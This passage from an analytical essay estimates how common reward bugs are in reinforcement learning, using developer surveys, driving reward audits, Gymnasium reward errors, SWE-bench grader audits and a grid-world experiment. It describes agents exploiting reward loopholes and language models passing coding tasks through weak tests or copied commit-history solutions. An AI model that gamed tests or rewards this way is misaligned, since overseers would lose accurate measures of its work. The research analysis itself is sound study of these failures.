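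The guides also borrow from one another. Rahtz and Stable Baselines3 both recommend Schulman's talk, and Achiam lists Schulman and Rahtz among his references. Their agreement that readers should normalise observations and run several seeds is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent authors would be.

Authors also have reason to write most about the faults that take longest to find. Suppose that in a hundred projects, 30 have a reward bug that the designer spots on video and fixes in two hours, and 10 have a normalisation error that takes a hundred hours to find. The reward bugs take a total of 60 hours and the normalisation errors 1,000. If authors gave each problem space in proportion to the time it took, rewards would get about 6% of the advice, even though reward bugs were three times as common. Reward bugs that go unnoticed take no debugging time, so nobody writes tips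 about them.

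## Developer surveys and counts of reported faults

Software researchers have tried to count faults by collecting developers' online posts and sorting them by cause. They draw mainly on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, and GitHub, where programmers share code and publicly list its problems as "issues".

Nikanjam, Morovati and colleagues (2021), in *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs*, made the first attempt to classify reported faults in deep reinforcement learning. They searched for posts tagged with reinforcement learning or with one of four popular software packages, and for issues in the packages' own lists. They kept 329 posts with an accepted answer and 432 closed issues, 761 items in all, and read them by hand. They discarded items that didn't concern fixing a bug, faults in the packages themselves, ordinary programming errors, and items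 whose cause they couldn't determine. That left 47 relevant bugs, from which they derived 27 labelled faults in 11 types.

In one of the posts, a developer's agent was learning to balance a pole on a cart and got stuck at a low score. The agent always took the action its network rated highest, so it never learned what the other actions would do. Nikanjam and colleagues call this fault missing exploration. The accepted answer told the developer to make the agent act at random with probability 2^(−n/30) in episode n, which starts at 1 and halves every 30 episodes.

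To check their fault types, they emailed a questionnaire to 210 people: 170 active contributors to reinforcement-learning projects on GitHub and 40 people who had written accepted answers on Stack Overflow. Nineteen replied, eight researchers and eleven developers. For each type, the respondents said whether they had ever encountered it, whether it was minor or major, and whether it was easy or hard to fix.

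| Fault type | Had met it | Called it major and hard to fix |
|---|---|---|
| No exploration | 89% | 63% |
| Too much or too little exploration | 89% | 42% |
| Wrong rule for learning from new experience | 89% | 32% |
| Networks updated too often or too rarely | 84% | 37% |
| Wrong network or parameters updated | 84% | 37% |
| Wrong calculation of how to adjust a network | 68% | 16% |
| Environment not reset or closed after an episode | 63% | 0% |
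| End of an episode missed or misjudged | 58% | 5% |
| Wrong final function on a network's output | 58% | 0% |
| Network output that does not fit the task | 47% | 5% |
| Environment not moved on to its next state | 37% | 5% |

With 19 respondents, 89% is 17 people and 37% is seven. Someone who met a fault once in five years counts the same as someone who meets it every week, so these figures show that the faults are familiar but not how often they occur.

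### Why the taxonomy has no reward bugs

None of the 11 types covers a reward function that rewards the wrong behavior, because Nikanjam and colleagues did not count that as a program fault. When they asked respondents what the list had missed, three named the definition of the problem, including evaluation metrics and reward functions. One of them wrote of "Problems related to defining reward systems for new environments for efficient learning." Nikanjam and colleagues set these comments aside as not directly related to program faults. Respondents raised problem definition more often than any other omission. The other answers concerned general coding errors, symptoms rather than causes, and a fault in ordinary neural networks.

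The parcel designer forgot to subtract a point for steps away from the door, which is an error in defining the problem, and she typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign, which is an ordinary programming error. The rules exclude both kinds of error, so a reward bug had little chance of being counted.

The requirement of an accepted answer probably removed more questions about rewards. The search returned 2,072 posts, and 1,743 of them had no accepted answer. Nikanjam and colleagues read a random 207 of these 1,743 and put 27% in a group that includes questions about applying reinforcement learning to a particular problem, such as a vehicle that must seek a target. They say such questions have no absolute answer. A question about how to reward the vehicle would be one of them. If the 27% holds for all 1,743 posts, the group contains about 470 questions, more than the 329 posts they kept.

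The absence of reward bugs from this taxonomy is therefore no evidence that they are rare.

### A taxonomy that includes rewards

Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) used similar methods in *μPRL* but came to a different result. They wanted realistic faults to plant in working agents, to see whether a set of tests would catch them. They focused on developers who apply a reliable library algorithm to an engineering problem, whereas in their view the earlier taxonomy describes mistakes made by people who write the algorithm from scratch. They collected 2,787 items, 1,120 from GitHub projects that use Stable Baselines3 and 1,667 from Stack Overflow and two related sites.

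Their taxonomy has 48 fault types in eight groups, and one group is called "Reward function". It contains eight types, or 17% of the total. Three concern the scaling of rewards, and one concerns the factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. The other four concern the definition of the reward:

- The reward comes too rarely for the agent to learn from it.
- The reward function is "suboptimal", for example because it has to balance several aims.
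- The reward function does not cover everything the agent might do.
- The designer uses potential-based shaping but does not set the score of the final situation to zero.

A reward that comes too rarely can still reward the right behavior, so rarity alone does not make it a reward bug. A suboptimal reward may or may not be a bug. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a four-legged robot rewarded for speed and penalized for vibration and energy use. Badly chosen weights on these terms might only slow its learning, or they might make standing still the best policy.

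The mistake with the final situation is a reward bug that is hard to see in the code. Over an episode, the parcel designer's repaired shaping gives the robot its final score less its starting score, where the score is minus the robot's distance to the door. A delivery therefore earns 0 − (−10) = 10 points in shaping, plus 5 for the parcel.

Suppose a stairwell is one metre from the door, and falling into it ends the episode. The fall earns −1 − (−10) = 9 points. A robot that delivers half the time, and otherwise ends up back where it started, earns 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 points on average. Falling down the stairs every time is therefore the better policy. If the designer sets the score of every final situation to 0, each episode earns the same 10 points in shaping, so delivering half the time earns 12.5 points on average, while falling earns 10.

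The 17% figure is a share of fault types, and each type counts once however many developers reported it. Sorting faults into types also depends on judgement, and the two people who labelled each item often disagreed at first. Their agreement was 0.546 before they discussed their differences and 0.926 afterwards, on a scale where 1 is perfect and researchers commonly reject data below 0.667.

Thomas and colleagues also removed posts with "how" in the title and posts without code. Both filters would exclude a post that is titled "How should I reward a robot for carrying a parcel?" and contains no code. Their count of reward faults is therefore more likely to be too low than too high, though it is hard to say by how much.

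### What developers ask and what they remember

Morovati, Tambon and colleagues (2023), in *Common Challenges of Deep Reinforcement Learning Applications Development*, counted difficulties of every kind, including confusion about theory. They found 3,083 Stack Overflow posts on deep reinforcement learning, kept the 927 with an accepted answer, then dropped 57 as irrelevant. Two people independently labelled each post. The largest group of questions (28.6%) was about understanding concepts. Another 14.8% were about how to call a library's functions, and 11.2% were requests for advice on designing a solution.

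Questions about rewards fall under three labels. "Reward" covers difficulties in implementing one. In the example that Morovati and colleagues give, a developer training an agent to play Flappy Bird didn't know how to turn a picture of the screen into a reward for scoring a point. They put questions about how to formulate a reward under "problem attributes", a part of the group on concepts that also covers questions about states and actions. They put requests for help in setting up a whole project under "design problem", even though the answer might have been mostly about the reward.

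Fewer than 7.5% of the questions carried "Reward", the narrowest of these labels, which covers implementing a reward. Difficulties specific to deep reinforcement learning account for 48.9% of the questions. Subtracting 28.6% for concepts, 11.2% for design and 1.6% for environments leaves 7.5%, which "Reward" shares with actions, observations, the calculation of training errors, and settings. The share that concerned rewards in any sense could be several times larger, since many of those questions would be filed under concepts or design.

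Morovati and colleagues then surveyed 65 practitioners about the 21 difficulties in the taxonomy. Rewards were the most commonly reported difficulty, with 86% of respondents saying they had faced it, followed by environments (83%), settings (80%) and problem design (75%). Of those who had faced difficulties with rewards, 68% called them major or critical, and 44% said they took a high level of effort to address.

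The 86% figure covers any trouble in implementing a reward, so it is not the share of practitioners who had written a reward bug. Such trouble could be leaving out a small penalty for each step that would have encouraged the agent to finish sooner. The figure presumably also includes respondents whose reward was sound but too sparse to learn from.

In *Deploying Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Yahmed, Abbassi and colleagues (2023) also counted questions, but only about deployment, when developers move an agent onto a server, a phone or a game engine. They identified 31 difficulties, of which those related to the environment were the most popular. None of the study's eleven categories of difficulty, as listed by Morovati and colleagues, is about rewards, because developers have usually settled an agent's reward before they deploy it.

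### Who posts and who replies

Morovati and colleagues attribute the gap between the posts and their survey to experience. Beginners ask what a symbol in a formula means, while people who have learned the basics spend more of their time on new problems, for which they have to write rewards. Of the survey's respondents, 86% had worked with deep reinforcement learning for at least a year and 46% for more than three years, and 52% said that understanding the concepts had not been difficult for them.

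People also post questions mainly when they cannot explain what they see. A designer who watches a video of her robot pacing back and forth can probably work out that pacing earns reward, so she fixes the reward without asking anyone. If the robot stands still, she may have no idea why and is more likely to ask for help. Reward exploits should therefore make up a smaller share of the failures in public questions than of those designers meet in practice.

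Morovati and colleagues concluded that experienced developers generally do not write about their difficulties on GitHub either. They searched the 100 most popular deep reinforcement learning repositories for the words "challenge", "difficult" and "complex", and found 746 occurrences. They read a random sample of 254, and none described a difficulty in developing an agent. A developer who fixes a reward bug may record only that she changed the reward function, or may record nothing.

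People who answer surveys are a selected group too. Nikanjam and colleagues got replies from 9% of the people they invited. Morovati and colleagues collected 2,531 email addresses from GitHub, and if they wrote to all of them, fewer than 3% replied. Over half of their 65 respondents were researchers or students. Someone who gave up on reinforcement learning after a month of failed runs is unlikely to have a GitHub project, so these surveys mostly reach people for whom it worked at least sometimes. People who had struggled might also have been keener to answer a questionnaire about difficulties, which would bias the sample in the other direction.

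The studies are not independent. Morovati and colleagues say their collection includes every Stack Overflow post that Nikanjam and colleagues used, and the two papers share authors. Thomas and colleagues loaded the labels from the 2021 taxonomy into their tool before they began. Where the taxonomies agree, for example that too little exploration is a common fault, the agreement is partly due to this overlap.

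### A survey about the latest reward function

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, avoided some of these problems by asking each practitioner about one recent case. They invited practitioners from the AI research divisions of two Fortune 500 companies and two American research universities, and included only people who had designed a reward function in the past year. Of the 24 who completed the survey, half had most recently worked on a robotics task.

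Twenty-two of the 24 practitioners (92%) had used trial and error to refine their latest reward function. Knox and colleagues had found that the practice was also pervasive in autonomous driving research.

This figure shows that respondents were rarely satisfied with their first attempts, but not that those attempts had reward bugs. The survey also asked whether respondents had seen suboptimal behaviour after training and what they did about it, and they could choose more than one answer.

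| What the respondent saw and did | Respondents out of 24 |
|---|---|
| The agent used a loophole in the reward, and the respondent changed the reward to remove it | 7 |
| Performance levelled off too low, and the respondent changed the reward to help the agent learn | 13 |
| Performance levelled off too low, and the respondent changed the algorithm or its settings | 11 |
| No suboptimal behaviour | 4 |

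Seven people reported a loophole, so at least 15 of the 22 (92%) who used trial and error did not. Treating that 92% as the rate of reward bugs would overstate the rate these practitioners reported by a factor of about three.

The count of seven out of 24 is more useful because it is 29% of a defined group, and each respondent answered about their latest reward design rather than their whole career. None of the practitioners' essays gives a comparable figure. But even if the 24 had been a random sample of reward designers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 49%.

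The 29% is a rate per project, and a project may include many versions of a reward function. If each designer had tried four versions, with the same independent risk p for each, then 1 − (1 − p)⁴ = 0.29 and p is about 8%. With ten versions, p is about 3%. Booth and colleagues did not ask their survey respondents how many versions they had tried, but in a separate experiment 30 people with training in the field tried an average of 4.1 each in under an hour, and a real project probably takes more. The rate per training run would be even lower if the agent did not find the loophole with some random seeds.

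The seven do not include everyone with a reward bug. The only suitable answer for someone who saw a loophole and left it in place was "other", which nobody chose. Respondents also could not report loopholes they never noticed, though most had checked in ways that would reveal a blatant exploit. Eighteen had watched the agent after training, and 15 had plotted some measure of performance.

Some of the 13 who changed the reward because performance levelled off may also have had a reward bug. The parcel designer whose step penalty made standing still the best policy would see performance stuck at zero, change the reward until the robot moved, and choose the answer about helping the agent to learn. If all 13 had been in her position and none were among the seven, 20 of the 24 would have had a reward bug. This is an extreme assumption, but the answers do not rule it out.

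Another feature of the survey pushes the rate up. Booth and colleagues surveyed only people who had recently designed a reward function, which left out everyone who trains agents on a ready-made game score. If those people ran half of all projects and never met an exploit, the rate across all projects would be about 15% rather than 29%. On the other hand, 15 of the 24 respondents had started from a reward function that someone else had written, which may have lowered the rate if its author had already removed the worst loopholes.

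A designer who had worked on six projects, each with a 29% risk of an exploit, would have an 87% chance of having met at least one. We would therefore expect the high percentages in the surveys that asked about whole careers even if most projects had no exploits.

Eleven respondents changed the algorithm or its settings, and seven closed a loophole. These numbers are closer than Irpan's description of reward hacking as "the exception" would suggest, but they count people rather than failures. A designer who closed one loophole and had thirty runs fail because of bad settings would be counted once in each group.

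## Audits of published reward functions and test environments

An auditor can find a reward bug by reading the reward function, even if no agent has exploited the bug and no designer has noticed it, but many papers leave out part of the function. In a 2021 audit of reward functions for autonomous driving, Knox and colleagues examined ten papers closely. Only one fully described the reward function, the discount factor γ, the length of a time step and the conditions that end an episode. For the other nine, the auditors had to ask the authors.

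### Nineteen driving papers and eight checks

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers. Thirteen were all the papers on reinforcement learning for driving that they could find at leading robotics and machine learning conferences and journals. The other six came from respected venues that specialise in driving. They picked the ten for close study arbitrarily. The sample covers almost all of the most visible research of the time, but it leaves out company projects and work that wasn't published in a good venue.

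They applied eight checks. Failing any of the first four means the reward function has a fault, while failing any of the last four is only a warning.

| Check | Result in the driving papers |
|---|---|
| Does the function include shaping that might change which policy is best? | 13 of 19 used shaping |
| Does it rank two drives in a different order than people would? | 7 of 9 did |
| Does it tolerate more risk than people would? | 9 of 9 did |
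| Did the trained agent learn to use a loophole? | No blatant case, one subtle one |
| Does it leave out an outcome that matters? | Not counted |
| Does it count one outcome twice? | Not counted |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | All 8 teams that described their process |
| Does the paper omit part of the problem's description? | 9 of 10 did |

The 13 shaped functions rewarded behaviour that usually goes with good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane, steering straight or overtaking. Such rewards can be wrong in some situations. For example, one function subtracted 0.01 for every lane change, which discourages a car from moving over to give an unpredictable pedestrian more room.

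Deciding what counts as shaping takes judgement. Knox and colleagues were confident that four papers used no shaping and found two others arguable. The reward function in one of those two rewarded the car for keeping to the right-hand lane when that lane was free. Some US states require this by law, so whether the reward counts as shaping depends on where the car drives.

Eight of the ten closely studied papers used shaping. None of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward or offered a guarantee, such as potential-based shaping provides, that the shaping left the best policy unchanged. Two acknowledged using shaping, and one of those, about a racing game, reported that its cars did not drive the best line, partly because the reward kept them in the middle of the track.

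### Crashing halfway or staying parked

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared two imaginary drives, one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it never leaves its parking space. They presumed that everyone concerned would prefer the parked car, and estimated the return of each drive under nine of the ten functions, leaving out the tenth because a collision appeared to be impossible in its task.

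One of the nine reward functions comes from the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, an open driving simulator. It gives 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 points for each km/h of speed gained. It subtracts 2 points if the car moves fully into the opposite lane, and 0.00002 points for total collision damage. On a one-kilometre route, a car that reaches 60 km/h, swerves across the lane and crashes after 500 metres scores about 501 points (500 + 3 − 2 − 0.00002), while a parked car scores 0.

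| Driving task | Penalty for the crash | Return: crash halfway | Return: parked | Return: arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving through a crowd (2019) | about 2,326 | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |
| Crossing an intersection (2018) | 10 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Roundabout (2019) | 10 | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Town driving, CARLA (2017) | 0.00002 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Town driving, CARLA (2018) | 100 | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
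| Town driving, CARLA (first paper of 2020) | 50 | 174.8 | −3,711 | 549.6 |
| Town driving, CARLA (second paper of 2020) | 1 | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Highway (2019) | 10 | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| Racing game (2018) | none | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |

Seven of the nine functions rank the crash above the parked car, or six of eight without the racing game, to which road safety does not apply. Knox and colleagues did not calculate returns for the nine papers outside the close study, but from reading them they expected a similar proportion.

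The returns depend on assumptions, including a route of one kilometre wherever a paper gave no length. These assumptions affect the returns more than they affect the ranking of the drives. For example, under the 2017 CARLA function, the car gains 3 points for reaching 60 km/h and loses about 2 in the crash, so crashing scores higher than parking on a route of any length.

The two functions that rank the drives correctly are the only two of the nine without shaping. Neither rewards the car for moving. Both subtract a little for each step, and one adds a point on arrival, so a car cannot build up points before it crashes. Under the other seven, the car gets reward at every step for speed, progress or keeping its distance, and a crash penalty of 10 or 50 is small beside the total. In the roundabout task, the crash penalty would have to rise from 10 to more than 661 for a crash to rank below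 parking.

### How many crashes make driving worthwhile

A function that ranks a crash below parking can still favour dangerous driving. To measure how dangerous, Knox and colleagues borrowed a tool from utility theory called the indifference point. Suppose a policy arrives with probability p and crashes halfway otherwise, and write G for the return of a single drive. The policy is exactly as good as staying parked when

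G_parked = p · G_arrive + (1 − p) · G_crash.

Solving for p gives

p = (G_parked − G_crash) / (G_arrive − G_crash).

If a reward function gives 100 points for arriving, −50 for crashing and 0 for parking, driving and parking have the same expected return when the probability p of arriving is 50/150 = 1/3. That is one arrival for every two crashes, and the three returns sum to zero (100 − 50 − 50 = 0).

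The result is easier to judge as a distance. For each crash, the policy completes p/(1 − p) full routes and half of the route on which it crashes, so

distance per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × route length.

With p = 1/3 and a one-kilometre route, that is (0.5 + 0.5) × 1 = 1 kilometre. A policy that crashes once per kilometre scores the same as parking, and a slightly safer one scores higher, even though the function ranks every crash below parking.

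For the seven functions that failed the previous check, the formula gives a negative p, which means they reward driving more than parking even if every trip ends in a crash.

The other two functions have true indifference points. In the intersection task, p is 9.1/10.9, or about 0.83. This means about five safe crossings per crash, and since a crossing is about 20 metres long, 0.11 kilometres per crash. In the crowd task, p is 0.96, which is about 25 safe drives of 40 metres per crash, or 1.02 kilometres. (The paper prints the crash return for this task as −515.71, but its own formula gives about −2,342, and only the second figure leads to the printed p.)

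For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far American drivers aged 16 and 17 travel between police-reported crashes, and multiplied their crash risk by 37 to represent drunk driving. Even the strictest of the nine functions would favour driving over parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the estimated rate for drunk teenagers.

Intersections are more dangerous than the average stretch of road, so distance per crash is a harsh measure for a task that consists only of an intersection, but this can't explain so wide a gap. The figure for drunk teenagers is roughly 2,000 kilometres per crash. To match it, a car would have to make about 100,000 safe crossings of 20 metres for each crash, while the intersection function requires only five.

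Raising the penalty can keep an agent from learning to drive. In the example with returns of 100, −50 and 0, a standard of 2,000 kilometres per crash would require a return of about −200,000 for a crash. An untrained agent that crashes on nine trips out of ten would then expect about −180,000 from driving and 0 from parking, so it would learn to stay parked. Knox and colleagues discuss this objection and suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well. Alternatively, the designer could use a small penalty as temporary shaping and raise it to its true value as the driving improves.

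### From a fault on paper to harm in training

All nine functions give the highest return to a car that arrives. Under the seven with the wrong order, arriving gives two or three times the return of crashing halfway, because a crash ends the episode and stops the reward. An agent that can drive without crashing therefore gains nothing from a crash.

The wrong order matters when the agent must choose between driving unsafely and not driving. On a real road, parking would be the right choice. In a simulator, a crash harms nobody and an agent that stays parked learns little, so the designers may have accepted an agent that kept driving and crashing early in training. Whether these functions have a reward bug depends on whether the designers wanted a policy for the road or a good score in a simulator.

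The audit also leaves out discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training, but this makes little difference to the order. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps per second, a car that drives at 60 km/h and crashes after ten seconds has a discounted return of about 105 under the 2017 CARLA function, while a parked car still has 0.

However, an agent could learn to exploit a different weakness in these functions. In the intersection task, the agent loses 0.05 points per second, and a crash earns 10.9 points less than a safe crossing. A bolder policy that saves one second per crossing but adds one crash in every 250 crossings would gain 0.05 points per crossing and lose 10.9/250, or about 0.044, so it would have a higher return than the safer policy.

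A researcher watching this agent would see a car that drives well and occasionally crashes, and she could easily blame incomplete training. Comparing the bold policy's return with a careful policy's return would show her that the reward was at fault. Only three of the eight closely studied papers with shaping reported returns. The others used measures such as success rates, which cannot distinguish a poor reward function from poor learning.

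Despite all these faults, Knox and colleagues saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, such as a car driving in circles to collect reward. If 15% of published driving functions had led to such loopholes, the chance of finding none in 19 papers would be 0.85¹⁹, or about 5%, so the rate among published functions was probably below 15%. The only learned loophole they identified was the racing car that kept to the middle of the track.

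The teams may have removed such loopholes before publication, as Knox and colleagues suspect. All eight teams that described their design process had used trial and error, and seven designers in the 24-person survey had recently closed a loophole. Both findings fit this explanation, but the papers alone are equally consistent with loopholes having been rare from the start.

Trial and error removes the faults that a designer can see, but a video of the agent won't show her that her reward function favours driving over not driving even for a car that crashes once per kilometre. She also tunes the reward with one algorithm and, Knox and colleagues suspect, with shorter training than for the final result. A loophole that takes a long time to learn might therefore not appear until the final run, or until someone reuses the function with a better algorithm.

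Even a carefully designed reward can have faults. Knox and colleagues tried to reward a car for progress, starting with the share of the route it completes. Under that reward, a taxi that always stops halfway earns the same as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. They would rather use the second taxi, but they found no simple repair, because the value of being dropped off halfway depends on why the passenger is travelling.

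Three years later, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive method for validating driving rewards apart from these eight checks. It concluded that one of them, checking whether a reward unintentionally encourages bad behaviour, is impossible to do by hand in a domain as complex as driving.

### Reward errors in standard environments

Many researchers never write a reward function, because they train agents in shared environments that come with one. Some of the best-known environments simulate simple robots in a physics engine called MuJoCo. They first appeared in 2016 in Gym, OpenAI's library of environments. The Farama Foundation maintains Gym's successor, Gymnasium, and its *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* estimates that hundreds if not thousands of papers have used the MuJoCo environments.

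Version 5 of these environments came out in October 2024 and corrected several errors in the rewards. The most common involved the "healthy" reward, which the robot should get for each step on which it has not fallen over. The code also gave this reward on the step when the robot fell. The foundation's version notes list this error for *Ant*, a four-legged robot, for *Hopper*, a one-legged robot, and for the balancing tasks *Inverted Pendulum* and *Inverted Double Pendulum*.

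An auditor who relied on the documentation would have missed the bug, because the Farama Foundation's page for version 4 of *Hopper* describes the reward as the designers intended it, given only for healthy steps.

The error adds only one point to an episode in which the robot falls, because by default the episode ends there. A robot that stays upright for a full episode of 1,000 steps earns 1,000 points for that alone. The extra point can reverse the order of two policies only if their expected returns are less than one point apart. Even so, the Farama Foundation reports that agents learn faster since the correction. A plausible reason is that the step on which the robot fell used to give the same reward as any other, so the agent could learn that falling was bad only from the reward it missed afterwards.

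Another error affected the penalty for hard contact with the ground. Users reported in a GitHub thread, *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3*, that the recorded forces were always zero with version 2.0 of the physics engine, so the penalty was also zero. This affected both Ant and Humanoid, a two-legged robot. Researchers who had installed different versions of the engine could train the same robot under different reward functions.

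This penalty is also small. Under the current defaults, it is 0.0005 times the sum of 78 squared force values, each limited to between −1 and 1, so it is at most 0.039 points per step, or 39 points per episode.

In the remaining cases, the reward for each action came one step late. Reacher, a simulated arm, loses points at every step for its distance from a target, and the Farama Foundation found that the code measured this distance before the arm moved. The total penalty for an episode therefore included the starting distance, which the arm cannot influence, but not the final distance. Pusher, an arm that pushes an object, had the same fault in two parts of its reward.

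| Reward error | Environments |
|---|---|
| Healthy reward paid on the step of the fall | Ant, Hopper, Inverted Pendulum, Inverted Double Pendulum |
| Contact penalty of zero | Ant, Humanoid |
| Distance measured before the movement | Reacher, Pusher |

The foundation lists 11 such environments, so at least seven of them, or 64%, had an error in the reward. The maintainers describe effects on the speed of learning and the comparability of results, but not robots that learned absurd behavior.

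The share also depends on what the maintainers call an error. CartPole, another balancing task in the same library, gives a point on the step when the pole falls. According to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes*, version 1.0 added a setting that stops this, but as an option rather than a correction. If the maintainers had treated the MuJoCo robots the same way, Hopper and the two pendulums would drop out of the count, leaving four of 11.

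The 64% can't be generalized to the whole library, because most of the other version changes in the release notes concern randomness, physics or how an episode ends. In Lunar Lander, for example, traces of one episode could carry over into the next.

Version 5 also corrected the log that records each part of the reward separately. In Ant, the entry for the movement penalty sometimes contained the contact penalty instead. A designer who followed PyTorch's advice to check whether her agent favoured one part of the reward could have reached the wrong conclusion because of this error in the log.

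Atari games give a less reliable count of reward bugs. The Q\*bert exploit in the digital evolution collection shows that at least one game awards points for something other than good play. One case among the usual benchmark's 57 games is only a lower limit, because it comes from an anecdote and not from a search through the other games.

### Audits of automatic graders

Developers of language models use software tests both to measure how well a model writes code and to reward it in training. When a test used for reward accepts bad code, that is a reward bug. In 2026, OpenAI audited two sets of coding tasks, SWE-bench Verified and the public part of SWE-Bench Pro. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, they contain 500 and 731 tasks respectively. Each task is based on a real change from a software project's history, and the model must write code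 that passes tests it cannot see.

In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI recommended that researchers stop using the benchmark. It had audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently. According to the website Useful Machines, 82 of them (59.4%) had material problems in the tests or the task description. Those 82 are 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks, which is the figure to compare with other audits. It is a minimum, since the other 362 tasks may also contain faults. People had reviewed all 500 tasks when the benchmark was made, so at least 82 faulty tasks passed that review.

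The sample left out tasks that a model passed. The audit could therefore find tests that reject good work, but it was much less likely to find tests that accept bad work, since those let a model pass.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a wider search, covering all 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. An automatic filter checked each task's instructions, tests and attempts by models, and flagged 286 tasks. Two separate reviews then examined only those 286. In one, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken (27.4% of all 731). In the other, five experienced software engineers reviewed each task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI combined these results into an estimate that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and stopped recommending the benchmark.

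Nobody examined the other 445 tasks as closely. If 5% of them were broken, the engineers' total of broken tasks would rise from 249 to about 271, or 37% of all tasks.

Much of the 30% comes from tests that enforce details the instructions never mention, instructions that omit something the tests require, and misleading instructions, so it is not a rate of reward bugs. In training, tasks with these faults would often withhold reward from good work, which makes learning harder but does not by itself reward unwanted work. Tests that check too little do reward unwanted work, because they let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, or about 69, while the agents' review put it at 4.1%, or about 30.

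These lower figures may be underestimates. The search relied partly on records of failed attempts, and a task with a weak test produces few failures. The engineers also found more than twice as many weak tests as the agents did, which suggests that they are hard to recognise even in tasks already flagged.

Models can sometimes pass broken tasks. OpenAI reports that the best models pass 80.3% of the 731 tasks, or about 587. Even if all 144 of its failures were on broken tasks, a model with this pass rate must have passed at least 56 of the 200 tasks that the reviewing agents judged broken. Weak tests can account for only about 30 of these passes. In the others, the model met requirements that its instructions omitted or described misleadingly, perhaps by inferring them from the surrounding code or by reproducing the original solution from memory.

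The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro for another reason. Some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes. Copied solutions pass even thorough tests, so an audit of the tests alone would not have found this problem.

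## An experiment in which trained researchers wrote reward functions

Booth and colleagues, who surveyed the 24 practitioners, also ran an experiment in which 30 people wrote reward functions for the same small task, and tested every function submitted. The experiment comes closest to measuring the rate of reward bugs per author, because the researchers knew how many functions they had collected, whereas auditors of published work see only the functions that survived until publication.

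The participants were 17 doctoral students, 7 advanced undergraduates, 5 master's students and one postdoctoral researcher from four American research universities. All had studied reinforcement learning in depth or used it in research. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings, and had to train at least three agents. They thought aloud while an experimenter took notes, and submitted their best combination five minutes before the end. Each received $40, plus $10 if an agent trained from their submission ranked among the top ten.

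### Four numbers for a grid

The task takes place on a small square grid with some walls, food in one corner and water in another. An episode lasts 200 steps. At each step the agent moves one square, eats or drinks. The agent is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty. At each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry.

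The reward function consists of four numbers, [a, b, c, d], one for each state of the agent's body.

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | a | b |
| Not hungry | c | d |

The function [0, 0, 1, 1] reproduces the task metric exactly, and every available algorithm could learn from it. A participant could therefore have avoided any reward bug by copying the metric, but 29 of the 30 participants (97%) shaped the reward. They tried 4.1 different reward functions on average, and only two people kept their first one.

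### The test and its result

To judge a submission, Booth and colleagues used value iteration, a method that calculates a nearly perfect policy from the rules of the environment. They calculated one policy for [0, 0, 1, 1] and another for the participant's reward function and discount factor γ, and ran each for 100 episodes. If both policies kept the agent fed for the same number of steps, they counted the function as valid for that layout of food and water. This test doesn't depend on exploration or lucky seeds, so it can find a reward bug that no trained agent has exploited.

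The first 12 participants worked on a 6 × 6 grid. They struggled, so the researchers gave the other 18 a 4 × 4 grid.

| Submitted functions | 6 × 6 grid | 4 × 4 grid | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Valid with food and water in neighbouring corners | 10 | 15 | 25 (83%) |
| Valid with food and water in opposite corners | 4 | 10 | 14 (47%) |

Sixteen of the 30 functions (53%) failed in the hardest layout. If the participants had been a random sample of such researchers, the true share could plausibly be from about 36% to 70%. The failure rate was 67% on the larger grid and 44% on the smaller one. With so few people, that difference could easily be due to chance, but one reason to expect it is that the longest walk from water to food is 16 steps on the larger grid and 9 on the smaller.

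### An agent that never leaves the water

One participant on the smaller grid submitted the reward function [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0]. It looks sensible because the best state earns the most and the worst state loses a little. The best policy under this function does the task when food and water are in neighbouring corners, but when the walk between them is longest, the best policy is to stay at the water and never eat.

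The chance of walking nine steps without becoming thirsty is 0.9⁹, or about 39%, so the agent would usually be unable to eat on arrival. If it becomes thirsty on the fifth step and turns back, it earns 0.5 on each of the first four steps, loses 0.05 on each of the next six, and earns 0.5 when it drinks, for a total of 2.2 points in 11 steps. Drinking for all 11 steps would have earned 5.5.

Even a lucky trip scores lower by comparison. The table, which ignores discounting, shows an agent that reaches the food, eats until it becomes thirsty and walks back.

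| Part of the trip | Steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Walking to the food, hungry but not thirsty | 9 | 4.5 |
| Eating until thirst strikes | 10 on average | 9.5 |
| Walking back, hungry and thirsty | 9 | −0.45 |
| Drinking | 1 | 0.5 |
| Whole trip | 29 | 14.05 |
| Staying at the water instead | 29 | 14.5 |

Staying at the water for a whole episode earns 100 points but scores 0 on the task metric. When the walk is only three steps, the agent does better by going for the food. A lucky trip takes 17 steps and earns 11.35 points, compared with 8.5 for staying at the water that long, and 73% of trips are lucky.

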